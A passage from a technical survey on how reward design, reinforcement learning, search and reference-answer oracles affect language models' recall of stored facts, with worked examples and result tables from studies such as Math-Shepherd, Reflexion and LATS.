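The function tanh compresses any number to between −1 and 1. A statement that moves M from −1 to 1 turns a wrong choice into a correct one and gets a reward of about 0.76. A statement that moves M from 1 to 2 only makes the model more confident in a correct choice and gets about 0.10. A statement that turns a correct choice into a wrong one gets a negative reward. Liu and colleagues preferred this formula to the change in the correct option's probability, which does not show whether the model's choice changed.

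Average accuracy on the development sets of five common-sense benchmarks rose from 55.07% to 60.36%. The statements also helped question-answering models that were not used in the training, so their benefit did not come only from the quirks of one model.

But before the reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues trained the statement-writing model to imitate statements from a version of GPT-3 about 16 times its size, so the method may have transferred facts from GPT-3 as well as eliciting facts that the smaller model already stored. The reward also did not depend on whether statements were true, so a false one could earn full credit if it pushed the answering model towards the correct option.

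### Passing the reward back to earlier steps

An outcome reward is available only at the end of a path, but a search has to choose between unfinished paths. It needs a step reward, which scores a partial path or a single step. One way to calculate a step reward is to count how many rollouts from that step reach the reference answer.

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) did this for mathematics problems, with eight rollouts from each step. If three of the eight reach the correct answer, the step's "soft" value is 3/8. They also define a "hard" value, which is 1 if any rollout is correct and 0 otherwise, so here it would be 1.

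In the lighthouse example, soft values estimate the chance of a correct answer after each kind of trace. The soft value is 0.70 after the model recalls the engineer's other lighthouses. An estimate from eight rollouts is rough, with a standard error of about 0.17 if the true value is 0.375.

Hard values are especially risky for factual questions because a model can guess correctly. If the model guesses evenly among four plausible answers after a useless step, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of the eight rollouts will be correct and the step will get full credit.

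*Math-Shepherd* used the hard values to train a process reward model, which predicts the value of each step and can score new solutions without a reference answer. When used to choose among 256 solutions to each problem, this model did better than one trained to score only whole solutions, by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on GSM8K and 1.7 to 4.1 points on the harder MATH500. The paper suggests that the advantage was smaller on GSM8K because its problems need fewer steps. Recalling a single fact may need even fewer, so step rewards could add little there.

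Running new rollouts from every step takes a lot of compute. *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (Chen, Liao et al., 2024) instead took step values from the running averages in a Monte Carlo tree search. A correct final answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1, so a step with three correct results out of eight would have a value of (3 − 5)/8, or −0.25. The language model learned to predict these values through an extra output layer. On a new problem, the search has no reference answer, so it uses the predicted values even for finished paths.

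Chan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Policy and Process Reward Models with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, applied a similar method to open-domain questions, many of which have no single correct answer. They used a separate reward model, rather than reference answers, to score the finished responses. They found that step values based only on rollouts were noisy, so they combined them with a second score that divides the final reward equally among the steps. If a five-step response scored 0.8, each step would receive 0.16. This score is more stable, but it cannot show which step recalled a fact. Their main tests measured instruction following, so the results do not show whether step rewards help with closed-book questions.

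### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

With exact matching or a simple judge reward, "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer. Guessing costs nothing, so a model trained on such a reward has no reason to abstain. One alternative is to give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −w for an error. If the model has a probability p of being correct, its average reward for answering is

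p − w · (1 − p)

Answering is better than abstaining when p is greater than w / (1 + w). If the penalty for an error, w, is 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be correct. If the penalty is 3, the threshold is 75%.

In the lighthouse example, the model is correct 25.5% of the time overall. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering would earn an average of −0.49, so the model should abstain. After a trace that recalls the engineer's other lighthouses, the model has a 70% chance of being correct, and answering would earn an average of 0.40. The reward therefore encourages the model to answer when its reasoning has helped and abstain otherwise.

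The penalty could also keep stored facts hidden. A model that rarely recalls a fact must keep guessing until it produces a correct answer that training can reinforce. If the penalty for errors is large, the model may learn to abstain first. A smaller penalty reduces this risk. With a penalty of 0.1, for example, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of being correct is above about 9%. *Beyond Reasoning* treats recall as a separate goal from reducing false answers, and its reward gives no special credit for abstaining.

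### Four traces under each rule

The table below applies these rules to four invented traces for the question about Louis Braille, with "1852" as the reference answer. In this example, every answer has the right format, and the judge accepts a full date but rejects a list. Without a trace, the probability of "1852" is 0.15. For the step values, the judge grades the answers from eight rollouts that start at the end of each trace. The table omits Rainier's reward because it needs a set of options and a second model.

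| | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C | Trace D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the trace | True facts about Braille's life | An invented quotation with the correct year | Three possible years | Nothing relevant |
| Final answer | "6 January 1852" | "1852" | "1850, 1851 or 1852" | "I don't know" |
| Exact match | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact match, with 0.5 for containment | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Judge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
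| Judge, with −1 for errors and 0 for abstaining | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Probability of "1852" | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Logarithm of that probability | −3.22 | −0.69 | −1.61 | −2.30 |
| Probability gained over no trace, with a minimum of 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Soft step value | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Hard step value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Trace A has the highest soft step value but the lowest likelihood, because the model is about to write a full date instead of the year alone. Containment gives the same credit to Trace A's correct date and Trace C's list of guesses. The hard step value is the same for every trace, since each leads to at least one correct rollout. None of the rules penalizes Trace B for its invented quotation.

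## Training a model with answer-based rewards

A search uses extra computation on every new question, usually without a reference answer to guide it. Training does the extra computation in advance, using questions with known answers to adjust the model's weights. If what the model learns carries over to new questions, it can recall more of its stored facts in a single attempt, without a search or a reference answer.

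### One group-relative update

The usual method compares several paths for the same question. Suppose a model writes eight paths for the lighthouse question, and only one ends with the correct engineer. That path gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0, so the average reward is 0.125. The advantage of a path is its reward minus this average:

- correct path: 1 − 0.125 = 0.875
- each wrong path: 0 − 0.125 = −0.125

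The update makes every token in a path more probable if the path's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. For example, if an advantage of 1 multiplied a path's probability by 1.10, the correct path would become about 9% more probable and each wrong path about 1% less probable. The trace gets the same credit as the answer, whether it helped the model recall the name or just came before a lucky guess.

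Ma and Hewitt use this version of the update, with eight paths per question. The widely used algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With one correct path out of eight, this gives 2.65 for the correct path and −0.38 for each wrong one. Both versions give a rare success more weight than a common one. If four of the eight paths were correct, each would have an advantage of only 0.5, or 1.0 under GRPO.

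If all eight paths are wrong, the average reward is 0 and so is every advantage, so the rewards for that question do not change the weights. The same happens if all eight are correct. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the questions a model most needs to learn from are therefore the least likely to provide a signal.

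A reward for format can reinforce wrong answers. Ma and Hewitt's reward subtracts 0.1 when the answer tags are missing. If all eight answers are wrong and one lacks the tags, the other seven each get an advantage of 0.0125, so the update reinforces them for their format.

### Learning from rare successes

A model can still learn from questions that it almost never answers correctly, because training can draw many samples. If a model is correct once in 128 attempts on average, a group of eight contains a correct answer only about 6% of the time. Over 20 such groups, or 160 samples, the chance of at least one correct answer is

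1 − (127/128)^160 ≈ 0.71

This calculation assumes that the success rate stays the same. In practice, the first success should make later ones more likely.

Actual runs may draw fewer samples per question. *Beyond Reasoning* drew five on each of eight passes through the data, or 40 in all, so a fact this rare had about a 27% chance of appearing. Ma and Hewitt used 32 questions per step for 1,240 steps, or about 40,000 questions. Their training set held more than 60,000, so the average question came up less than once. The model had little chance to practise any particular fact, so its gains must come mostly from a general change in how it answers.

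### Training a model to reason about trivia

Before training, Ma and Hewitt checked whether reasoning models already recall facts as well as they can. They added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four models that reason by default. Accuracy on TriviaQA and Natural Questions rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. For GPT-OSS-20B, it rose from 60.1% to 61.2% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 32.0% on Natural Questions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the same phrase lowered accuracy in three of the four models.

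They conclude that models do not reason their best by default when recalling facts. But the contrast with mathematics is weak. Only four of the eight gains in recall were statistically significant, and GPT-5.2, the strongest model, gained slightly more on MATH than on either set of factual questions.

They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA and tested it on five datasets. The table gives exact match and their more lenient measure, which checks only whether the extracted answer contains a reference answer.

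| Test set | Measure | Before training | Fine-tuned on correct traces | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Exact match | 36.5% | 38.8% | 63.6% |
| | Lenient | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | Exact match | 6.0% | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| | Lenient | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | Exact match | 7.5% | 7.3% | 17.0% |
| | Lenient | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | Exact match | 1.8% | 1.9% | 3.3% |
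| | Lenient | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | Exact match | 71.5% | 72.5% | 74.5% |

On TriviaQA, reinforcement learning raised the lenient score by 9.9 points, far less than it raised exact match. Much of the exact-match gain therefore came from learning to word answers as the dataset does, so the lenient score measures recall better. The lenient score rose by 4.2 points on Natural Questions, 2.1 on HotpotQA (whose questions combine several facts), and 0.6 on SimpleQA, which was not statistically significant.

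The middle column gives the results of training without reinforcement learning. Ma and Hewitt sampled traces from the original model, kept 40,000 that led to correct answers, and fine-tuned the model on them. On TriviaQA, this achieved a little over a third of the lenient gain. The method never lowers the probability of wrong paths. All its traces come from the original model, whereas reinforcement learning keeps drawing new ones from the model as it improves. Randomly selected correct traces also come mostly from questions the model already answers well.

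Training on the reference answers alone, with a stock phrase in place of the trace, made the model worse. It then scored about 26% on TriviaQA by a similar lenient measure, whereas the original model had scored 45.2% even with a blank trace.

The traces did not visibly improve with reinforcement learning. Their average length on TriviaQA grew from 94 to 107 tokens, but in many of the questions that the model got right only after training, it named the correct answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and then answered "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model's whole trace was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." Columbia University's *Helping Language Models Reason to Remember the Knowledge They Already Have*, a summary of the study, suggests that the model may look like it is guessing confidently when it has correctly recognized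 that it does not need to reason at length.

In the Kipling example, training seems to have raised the p(y|x,c) term in the sum over traces, even though the trace contains almost nothing. Forcing the trained model to leave its trace blank would show how much of the overall gain remains without reasoning, but Ma and Hewitt report that test only for models before this training.

### Training without reasoning traces

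*Beyond Reasoning* is a useful control because its models answer without a reasoning trace, so better traces cannot explain their gains. The researchers trained the models using GRPO with their judge-based reward, and removed test questions about facts that also appeared in the training data. They compared this with three other kinds of training. The table gives the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

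| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 24.8% | 20.5% | 4.4% |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 57.3% | 26.2% | 25.8% | 4.4% |
| Reference answers preferred over a frequent wrong answer | 57.5% | 25.5% | 21.2% | 4.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers | 59.5% | 29.7% | 24.9% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.2% | 39.1% | 27.1% | 4.3% |

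Across all 12 combinations of model and dataset, reinforcement learning produced an average relative gain of about 27%. Without SimpleQA, the average was about 36%, or 10 percentage points in absolute terms. Larger models gained too, with Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rising from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. On the three datasets where training helped, neither step-by-step prompting nor majority voting matched reinforcement learning.

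Some of this gain may come from clearer answers, as the human check of the judge suggested. Training may also teach a model what kind of answer a dataset expects. On PopQA, fine-tuning on reference answers produced a gain about four-fifths as large as reinforcement learning did. This fine-tuning could not have taught the model the tested facts, but it may have taught the form of the answers or which answers are common. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the same fine-tuning produced only about a seventh and a tenth of the gain from reinforcement learning, so this explanation fits those datasets less well.

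No method made a meaningful difference on SimpleQA. The models started at about 4%, so most groups of five contained no correct answer, and the researchers attribute the poor results to the lack of rewards. But models trained on the other datasets, where rewards were more frequent, also gained little on SimpleQA. Many of its facts may be missing from models of this size.

### Which facts training recovers

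The researchers also examined which errors training corrected. For each Natural Questions test item that a model had answered wrongly by greedy decoding, they counted how many of 128 samples drawn before training were correct.

| Correct samples out of 128 before training | Share answered correctly after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

Training mostly makes the model more likely to give answers that it already gave some of the time. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, shows the same pattern. On Natural Questions, one or two samples from a trained model are about as likely to include a correct answer as 16 or 32 from the original, and the two models score nearly the same at k = 256. Training therefore replaces most of a search over dozens of samples, and it removes the need for an oracle to pick out the correct one.

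*Beyond Reasoning* treats the repairs in the first row as evidence of deeply suppressed facts. This is plausible, since a model that is correct once in 128 attempts on average will produce no correct answer in 128 samples about 37% of the time. But a model that changes its answer will also sometimes guess correctly. Training a model on unrelated material and counting how many of the same questions it then gets right would help estimate how many repairs to expect by chance.

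### The value of hard training questions

To find out which training questions were most useful, the researchers sorted them in the same way and trained separate models on equal-sized subsets. They measured what share of the gain from training on all the data each subset recovered. For example, if full training raised accuracy from 30% to 46%, a subset that raised it to 38% would recover half the gain.

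| Correct samples out of 128 before training | Share of the full gain recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 3–64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

The hardest questions made up only about 18% of the training data, but training on them together with the middle group recovered the full gain. This is surprising, because a question with no correct answer in 128 samples should mostly produce groups with no signal. The average reward on these questions started near zero but rose steadily. The researchers attribute this to rare correct answers that turned up during training and that the updates reinforced.

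The original success rates may be too low to explain this. At a success rate of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one correct answer in 40 samples is only about 4%. But the repair rates show that training on some questions also improves answers to others, so a few early successes could make later successes on different questions more frequent. The easiest questions help less because the model often answers them correctly in all five samples.

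### Filtering paths by the knowledge they use

Both studies found that fine-tuning a model on its own correct outputs helps less than reinforcement learning. *Beyond Reasoning* attributes the difference to the lack of a penalty for wrong answers in fine-tuning. Outdated samples cannot explain the difference in that study, because the fine-tuning used new samples from the latest model in every round.

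A better filter might also help, since a poor reasoning trace can still end in a correct answer. *K-STaR* (Li and Zhang, 2026) has the model first list the knowledge a question requires as short statements, such as "Wearing hats is not a universal requirement for work". The model writes five lists per question and ten reasoning traces per list, labeling each step with the statement it uses. The method then discards traces with wrong answers and keeps the list that most often led to the correct answer.

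It ranks the remaining paths by how common their statements are. A statement's score is the number of times it appears in the correct paths, divided by the number for the most frequent statement. Each transition from one statement to the next gets a score in the same way. For a path with z statements,

path score = (sum of statement scores + sum of transition scores) / (2z − 1)

If a path uses three statements with scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.8, and its two transitions score 1.0 and 0.5, the path's score is the average of all five, 0.78. The model then trains on up to three of the highest-scoring paths for each question. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two sets of common-sense questions.

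| Training data | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 78.0% |
| Reference answers without traces | 72.0% | 85.8% |
| Paths filtered only by final answer | 72.3% | 81.4% |
| Paths filtered only by statement frequency | 76.8% | 80.2% |
| Both filters | 78.6% | 86.7% |

The frequency filter helped more than checking the final answer on CommonsenseQA. Training on the answers alone came within a point of the full method on StrategyQA, so the traces added little there. Both datasets offer fixed choices, which makes them a weak test of recall. A frequent statement may be false, because the score measures agreement among paths that reached the correct option.

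Repeating the process for five rounds on CommonsenseQA raised accuracy from 69.0% to 78.6%, with nearly all of the gain in the first three rounds, but it also made the model's paths less varied. The share of distinct statements fell from 92% to 62%, and the share of paths that closely resembled others rose from zero to 42%. Li and Zhang warn that this loss of variety could limit how well the model handles new problems.

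### Searching the model's own memory

*SSRL* (self-search reinforcement learning; Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to imitate a web search inside its own trace. The model is prompted to write a search query whenever it lacks information, and then to write the search results itself. The model uses no search engine, so the results come entirely from its weights.

They trained models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, mainly rewarding correct final answers. These are the exact-match scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the average taken over six datasets, four of which require combining facts:

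| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, no training | 23.0% | 46.6% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with ordinary traces | 39.2% | 59.8% | 38.6% |
| SSRL | 48.0% | 62.6% | 43.1% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced three-quarters of the average gain, and the imitation search added the rest. All the scores use exact match, so some of the improvement over the untrained model may again come from how the answers are worded.

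The updates excluded the tokens in the self-written search results, which improved accuracy. Training therefore acted directly on the queries and the reasoning around the results, but affected the results themselves only through the shared weights. When a frozen copy of the original model wrote the results instead, training failed and the average fell to 22.4%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the model being trained should supply its own information. But rewards stalled or fell sharply after about 100 steps, so the failure may be due more to unstable training than to the source of the information.

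Before training, they also compared search strategies on factual questions at equal token budgets, a comparison the studies of tree search had not made. Plain repeated sampling gave higher coverage than a version that generated each set of search results in a separate turn. It also did at least as well as adding "Wait, wait, wait" to make the model reconsider. More elaborate procedures may therefore be a poor use of computation when a question mainly requires recall.

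### Whether training reveals ability or adds it

If training only makes existing paths more probable, the original model should be able to solve the same problems with enough samples. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with few samples per problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of samples grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about nine points ahead of its trained version with 128 samples per problem.

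Training can raise accuracy while lowering coverage. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2%. If training raises the first rate to 60% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises from 6% to 30%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues present further evidence that the trained models' abilities come from the original models. On a set of competition problems, the original model could also solve nearly all the problems that a trained model could. The original model was also likely to write the trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger model's traces did expand the range of problems it could solve.

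High coverage could also come from lucky guesses, so the researchers read every solution with a correct answer to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. The original model had at least one valid trace for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) found that lucky guesses were a larger problem on five mathematics benchmarks. It confirmed that an original model catches up with its trained version at large k, but attributed part of this to flawed solutions with correct answers. Its alternative measure, which counts a correct answer only if a judge model also accepts the trace, favours the trained model.

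Other replies argue that the limit depends on how researchers train the model. Cai and colleagues cite ProRL (2025) as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can expand what a model can solve. In their own mathematics experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning changed pass@256 by −0.5 points on average. When they first trained the models on a few of a teacher model's solutions to problems at the edge of the models' ability, pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above that of the original models. This shows that training can add ability when it has outside help, in this case the teacher's solutions.

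Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* that even ordinary reinforcement learning improved pass@k across a wide range of k. They suggest that their results differ from Yue's because they used a different original model and more samples during training, up to 64 per problem.

They also tested whether hints could bring out solutions that sampling missed. For each of 4,428 competition problems, they drew 64 samples without help and 64 with the first 80% of the sentences in a human solution:

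| Outcome | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| Solved without the hint | 68.58% |
| Solved with the hint | 70.82% |
| Solved only with the hint | 5.85% |
| Solved only without the hint | 3.61% |

The extra 5.85% suggests that the model could produce some solutions that it was very unlikely to find without guidance. Some of the gain may be luck, since a second set of 64 unaided samples would have solved a few problems that the first set missed. Fine-tuning on solutions from both kinds of sampling before reinforcement learning raised the final score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, from 67.1% to 70.0%.

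### What carries over to facts

With factual questions, as with mathematics, a group of answers that are all wrong gives no training signal. The trained model's lead in pass@k also shrinks as k grows in both domains. On the factual questions in *Beyond Reasoning*, the original model nearly catches up at k = 256, while in mathematics it often overtakes the trained model.

High coverage is harder to interpret for factual questions than for programming problems, because a short name or a year is easier to guess than a program that passes a full set of tests. Before any training in *SSRL*, Llama-3.1-8B reached 81.2% on TriviaQA with 1,024 samples, and the 70-billion-parameter version reached 81.4%. The larger model probably stores more facts, so coverage with this many samples may be a poor measure of what either model knows.

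Checking whether a reasoning trace is valid does not transfer well to factual recall, since even meaningless filler can help a model recall a fact. Unlike part of a mathematical solution, which can leave the model work to do, a hint about a date may give the date away. Training on the result could then teach the model a date that it never stored.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model new facts without hints, because the reward depends on the correct answer. Suppose a model does not know when an obscure engineer was born and guesses among 50 plausible years. When it happens to guess the right year, it is rewarded, and the update makes that year more probable. A rise in accuracy on a training question therefore does not show that the model stored the fact beforehand. The rewards provide no information about the answer to a test question on a different fact, but training can still improve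 the model's guesses.

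## Using reference answers during decoding

Reinforcement learning uses reference answers during training, but the trained model answers new questions without them. Some search methods use the reference answer to the very question they are trying to answer. Their scores can look like ordinary accuracy, but no one could achieve them on a question whose answer isn't already known.

A reference answer has four main uses:

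| Use | When | Reference answers it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding paths | During training | Those for the training questions |
| Steering a search | During decoding | The one for the test question |
| Deciding when to stop | During decoding | The one for the test question |
| Scoring the output | After decoding | The one for the test question |

Using a reference answer to steer the search or decide when to stop can change what the system produces, while using it only to score finished output cannot. In the lighthouse example, a steered search would continue a trace because its rollouts end in the right engineer's name. A search that used the answer to decide when to stop would keep trying until it produced that name. Miyamoto and colleagues used reference answers to steer the search in their physics experiment.

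### Perfect selection and coverage

Suppose a system samples N independent paths, and an oracle picks a correct one whenever there is one. The system fails only if all N paths are wrong. If each path is correct with probability p, its accuracy on the question is

1 − (1 − p)^N

which is pass@N. Averaged over questions, the accuracy of a perfect selector is therefore the same quantity as coverage.

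Stopping at the first correct path saves computation without changing accuracy. In the lighthouse example, p is 0.255. With up to three tries, the system succeeds on the first with probability 25.5%, on the second with 19.0% and on the third with 14.2%. The total is 58.7%, which equals the chance that at least one of three paths is correct, 1 − 0.745³. With a limit of ten tries, the system would need about 3.7 on average and reach the same 95% accuracy as if it always drew ten.

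A method that makes up to N attempts and stops when one matches the reference answer should therefore be judged by whether it beats pass@N from plain sampling. Beating a single sample or a majority vote is weak evidence that the method helps, because a single sample gets only one attempt and a majority vote doesn't use the reference answer.

Feedback can also raise a score above pass@N by ruling out wrong answers, without improving the model's recall. In the earlier voting example, the famous engineer had a probability of 0.40 and the correct one 0.255. If an oracle rejects the famous engineer and the model never repeats that name, the correct answer's share of the remaining probability is 0.255/0.60, or 42.5%.

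### Self-correction with and without labels

In self-correction, a model reviews its own answer and tries again. Several early studies reported large gains from this. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced those gains to the use of correct labels. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the process stopped as soon as the answer matched the label. In the other, the models had no labels and had to review every answer.

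| Model | Dataset | First answer | Stopping when correct | One round, no labels | Two rounds, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

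Accuracy rose in all six cases with labels and fell in all six after two rounds without them. The HotpotQA test comes closest to measuring factual recall because it was closed-book, but it had only 100 questions.

The labels gave the models more tries at questions they had answered wrongly and kept them from revising correct answers. The second effect mattered most on CommonSenseQA, where GPT-3.5's accuracy halved after one review without labels. Huang and colleagues explain that the wrong options in this dataset often seem relevant, so a prompt to find problems can lead the model to switch to one of them.

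They replaced the model's corrections with random guesses to show that a gain with labels proves little. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so guessing a new option each time until the label signals a correct answer always succeeds within five tries. GPT-4 first chose the right option 82.0% of the time, which leaves 18.0% of questions with four untried options. One random guess at each of these raises accuracy to 86.5%, and a second, from the three options left, raises it to 91.0%. GPT-4's own corrections reached only 85.5%. GPT-3.5 did slightly better than guessing, with 89.7% against 87.9%.

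Later results for self-correction without labels are more favorable. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that various self-correction methods, some using outside feedback, can improve accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. Models already trained to reason gained little, and a simple step-by-step prompt was competitive with the self-correction methods.

### Feedback in Reflexion and Language Agent Tree Search

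Two well-known methods used reference answers on HotpotQA. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model wrote a short reflection after each failed attempt and read it before the next one. Between attempts, a program checked whether the model's answer exactly matched the reference and told the model whether it had succeeded. The model retried each failed question until it had failed three times in a row. The text the model read did not include the correct answer, so the paper is right that the model had no access to it, but the program that decided whether the model should try again did.

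Reflexion improved accuracy on 100 HotpotQA questions by 20 points. Retrying without reflections solved none of the questions that had failed at first, so the paper attributes the gain to the reflections and not the extra tries. It is surprising that retrying solved none, since more samples usually produce at least a few more correct answers. In the paper's fairest comparison, reflection scored 8 points higher than a version that was given its previous attempt but wrote no reflection. That test supplied the relevant Wikipedia passages, so it measured reading and reasoning more than recall.

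Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023) state in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* that they use an "oracle setup" for HotpotQA. Their method, LATS, is a Monte Carlo tree search. Whenever a path ends in an answer, the environment checks it against the reference answer. The search stops if the answer is correct. Otherwise, the result is passed back up the tree to guide later exploration, and the model writes a reflection that it reads on later attempts.

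They also tested a version without Wikipedia, in which GPT-3.5 had to rely on its own knowledge. The sampling and search methods could each generate up to 50 paths for each of 100 questions.

| Method | Feedback from the reference answer? | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | No | 32% |
| Step-by-step prompt | No | 34% |
| Majority vote | No | 38% |
| Tree of Thoughts | Yes | 55% |
| Reasoning via Planning | Yes | 60% |
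| LATS | Yes | 62% |

The largest jump, from 38% to 55%, occurs when the methods start using the reference answer. The paper does not report coverage from 50 ordinary samples, which would show how much of that jump came from searching. The top two of the three search methods, which all had the same feedback, differ by two questions.

The paper's highest score, 71%, came from a version that first answered from memory and used Wikipedia only if that answer didn't match the reference answer. A real system would need another way to detect a wrong answer.

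Neither paper depended on reference answers throughout. For programming, LATS searched with model-written tests and used the official tests only to score the final program.

### Recent studies that declare the oracle

Newer studies tend to label the oracle condition clearly and use it to isolate one ability. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) test whether models can find the faulty step in their own reasoning. In their method, Thought-ICS, a model writes its trace one step at a time. If an oracle rejects the final answer, the model names the first faulty step. The system deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there. This repeats for up to ten rounds. A comparison method, Token-ICS, starts with the same first answers but treats each trace as continuous text, so the model must quote the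 faulty passage.

The study covers eight open-weight models and six benchmarks. Averaging its published results over the models gives these figures:

| Method | Oracle? | All problems | CommonSenseQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | No | 51.4% | 79.3% | 36.3% |
| Majority vote over 10 samples | No | 59.2% | 82.9% | 39.4% |
| Token-ICS | Yes | 66.7% | 89.0% | 61.8% |
| Thought-ICS | Yes | 71.9% | 91.5% | 68.5% |

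The 5-point advantage of Thought-ICS over Token-ICS is good evidence that separate steps help, because both methods had the same oracle. The 13-point advantage over the majority vote is not a fair measure of the method, because on CommonSenseQA and GPQA, which are multiple-choice, guessing every option in turn with the same oracle would have scored 100%. Thought-ICS fell short of this partly because the prompt for a new attempt did not mention the rejected answer. When a problem took several rounds, about 47% of attempts repeated the previous answer.

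Samanta and colleagues also replaced the oracle with the model's own checks. The accuracy of the six Llama and Qwen models then changed by −0.4 to +3.9 points, far less than the 15 to 31 points they had gained with the oracle. The two GPT-OSS models still gained 15.9 and 22.2 points. But they wrote their first solutions in about 500 tokens, with their usual reasoning switched off, and then used more than 10,000 tokens to check them. Most of their gain was in mathematics, and they improved by only 2 and 4 points on CommonSenseQA.

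In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) told models only whether their previous answer was correct and asked them to reconsider. The task was to match an answer to a mathematics question with the reasoning behind it, with four options to choose from. Compared with revision without feedback, this added between 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 7.4 points (GPT-4o). The table gives the other results. Its last column shows what a program would score if it kept every correct first answer and replaced every wrong one with a random choice from the other three options.

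| Model | First answer | Revision without feedback | Revision with feedback | Wrong answers corrected | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 75.0% | 74.1% | 77.6% | 17.1% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 77.6% | 75.7% | 81.6% | 16.8% | 85.1% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 82.9% | 80.7% | 87.2% | 37.2% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 79.1% | 86.5% | 33.4% | 86.7% |

All four models scored below random replacement, although GPT-4o came very close. Random replacement would correct 33.3% of wrong answers. Only Claude and DeepSeek-R1, at 41.3%, clearly exceeded that rate, and Claude lost its advantage by changing a few answers it had been told were correct. Mistral and Llama corrected only about half as many as random replacement would. Tao and colleagues suggest that one bit of feedback is often too little to overcome a confident wrong answer.

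Part of the gain came from keeping answers that were already correct. Llama's advantage over unaided revision was 5.9 points, but 1.9 of those points only made up for what unaided revision had lost.

### Whether such results are legitimate

In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) class self-correction methods that use reference answers, including Reflexion on HotpotQA, as unrealistic. They argue that experiments with these methods cannot show whether models can correct themselves, with or without outside information, or whether self-correction beats other approaches. The Reflexion paper applies a similar standard to programming. It describes earlier methods as ineligible to report pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, because they rely on the true test cases. Reflexion's own HotpotQA scores don't meet that standard because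 they also depend on reference answers.

The main argument for using an oracle is that it separates the ability to recognize a wrong answer from the ability to find a better one. A model may fail to improve an answer because it lacks either ability, but with an oracle it needs only the ability to find a better answer. Samanta and colleagues use an oracle for this reason, and Zhou and colleagues say it lets them compare methods when the feedback is good. Huang and colleagues also accept that labels can be useful when the answer is already known and the aim is to study the reasoning.

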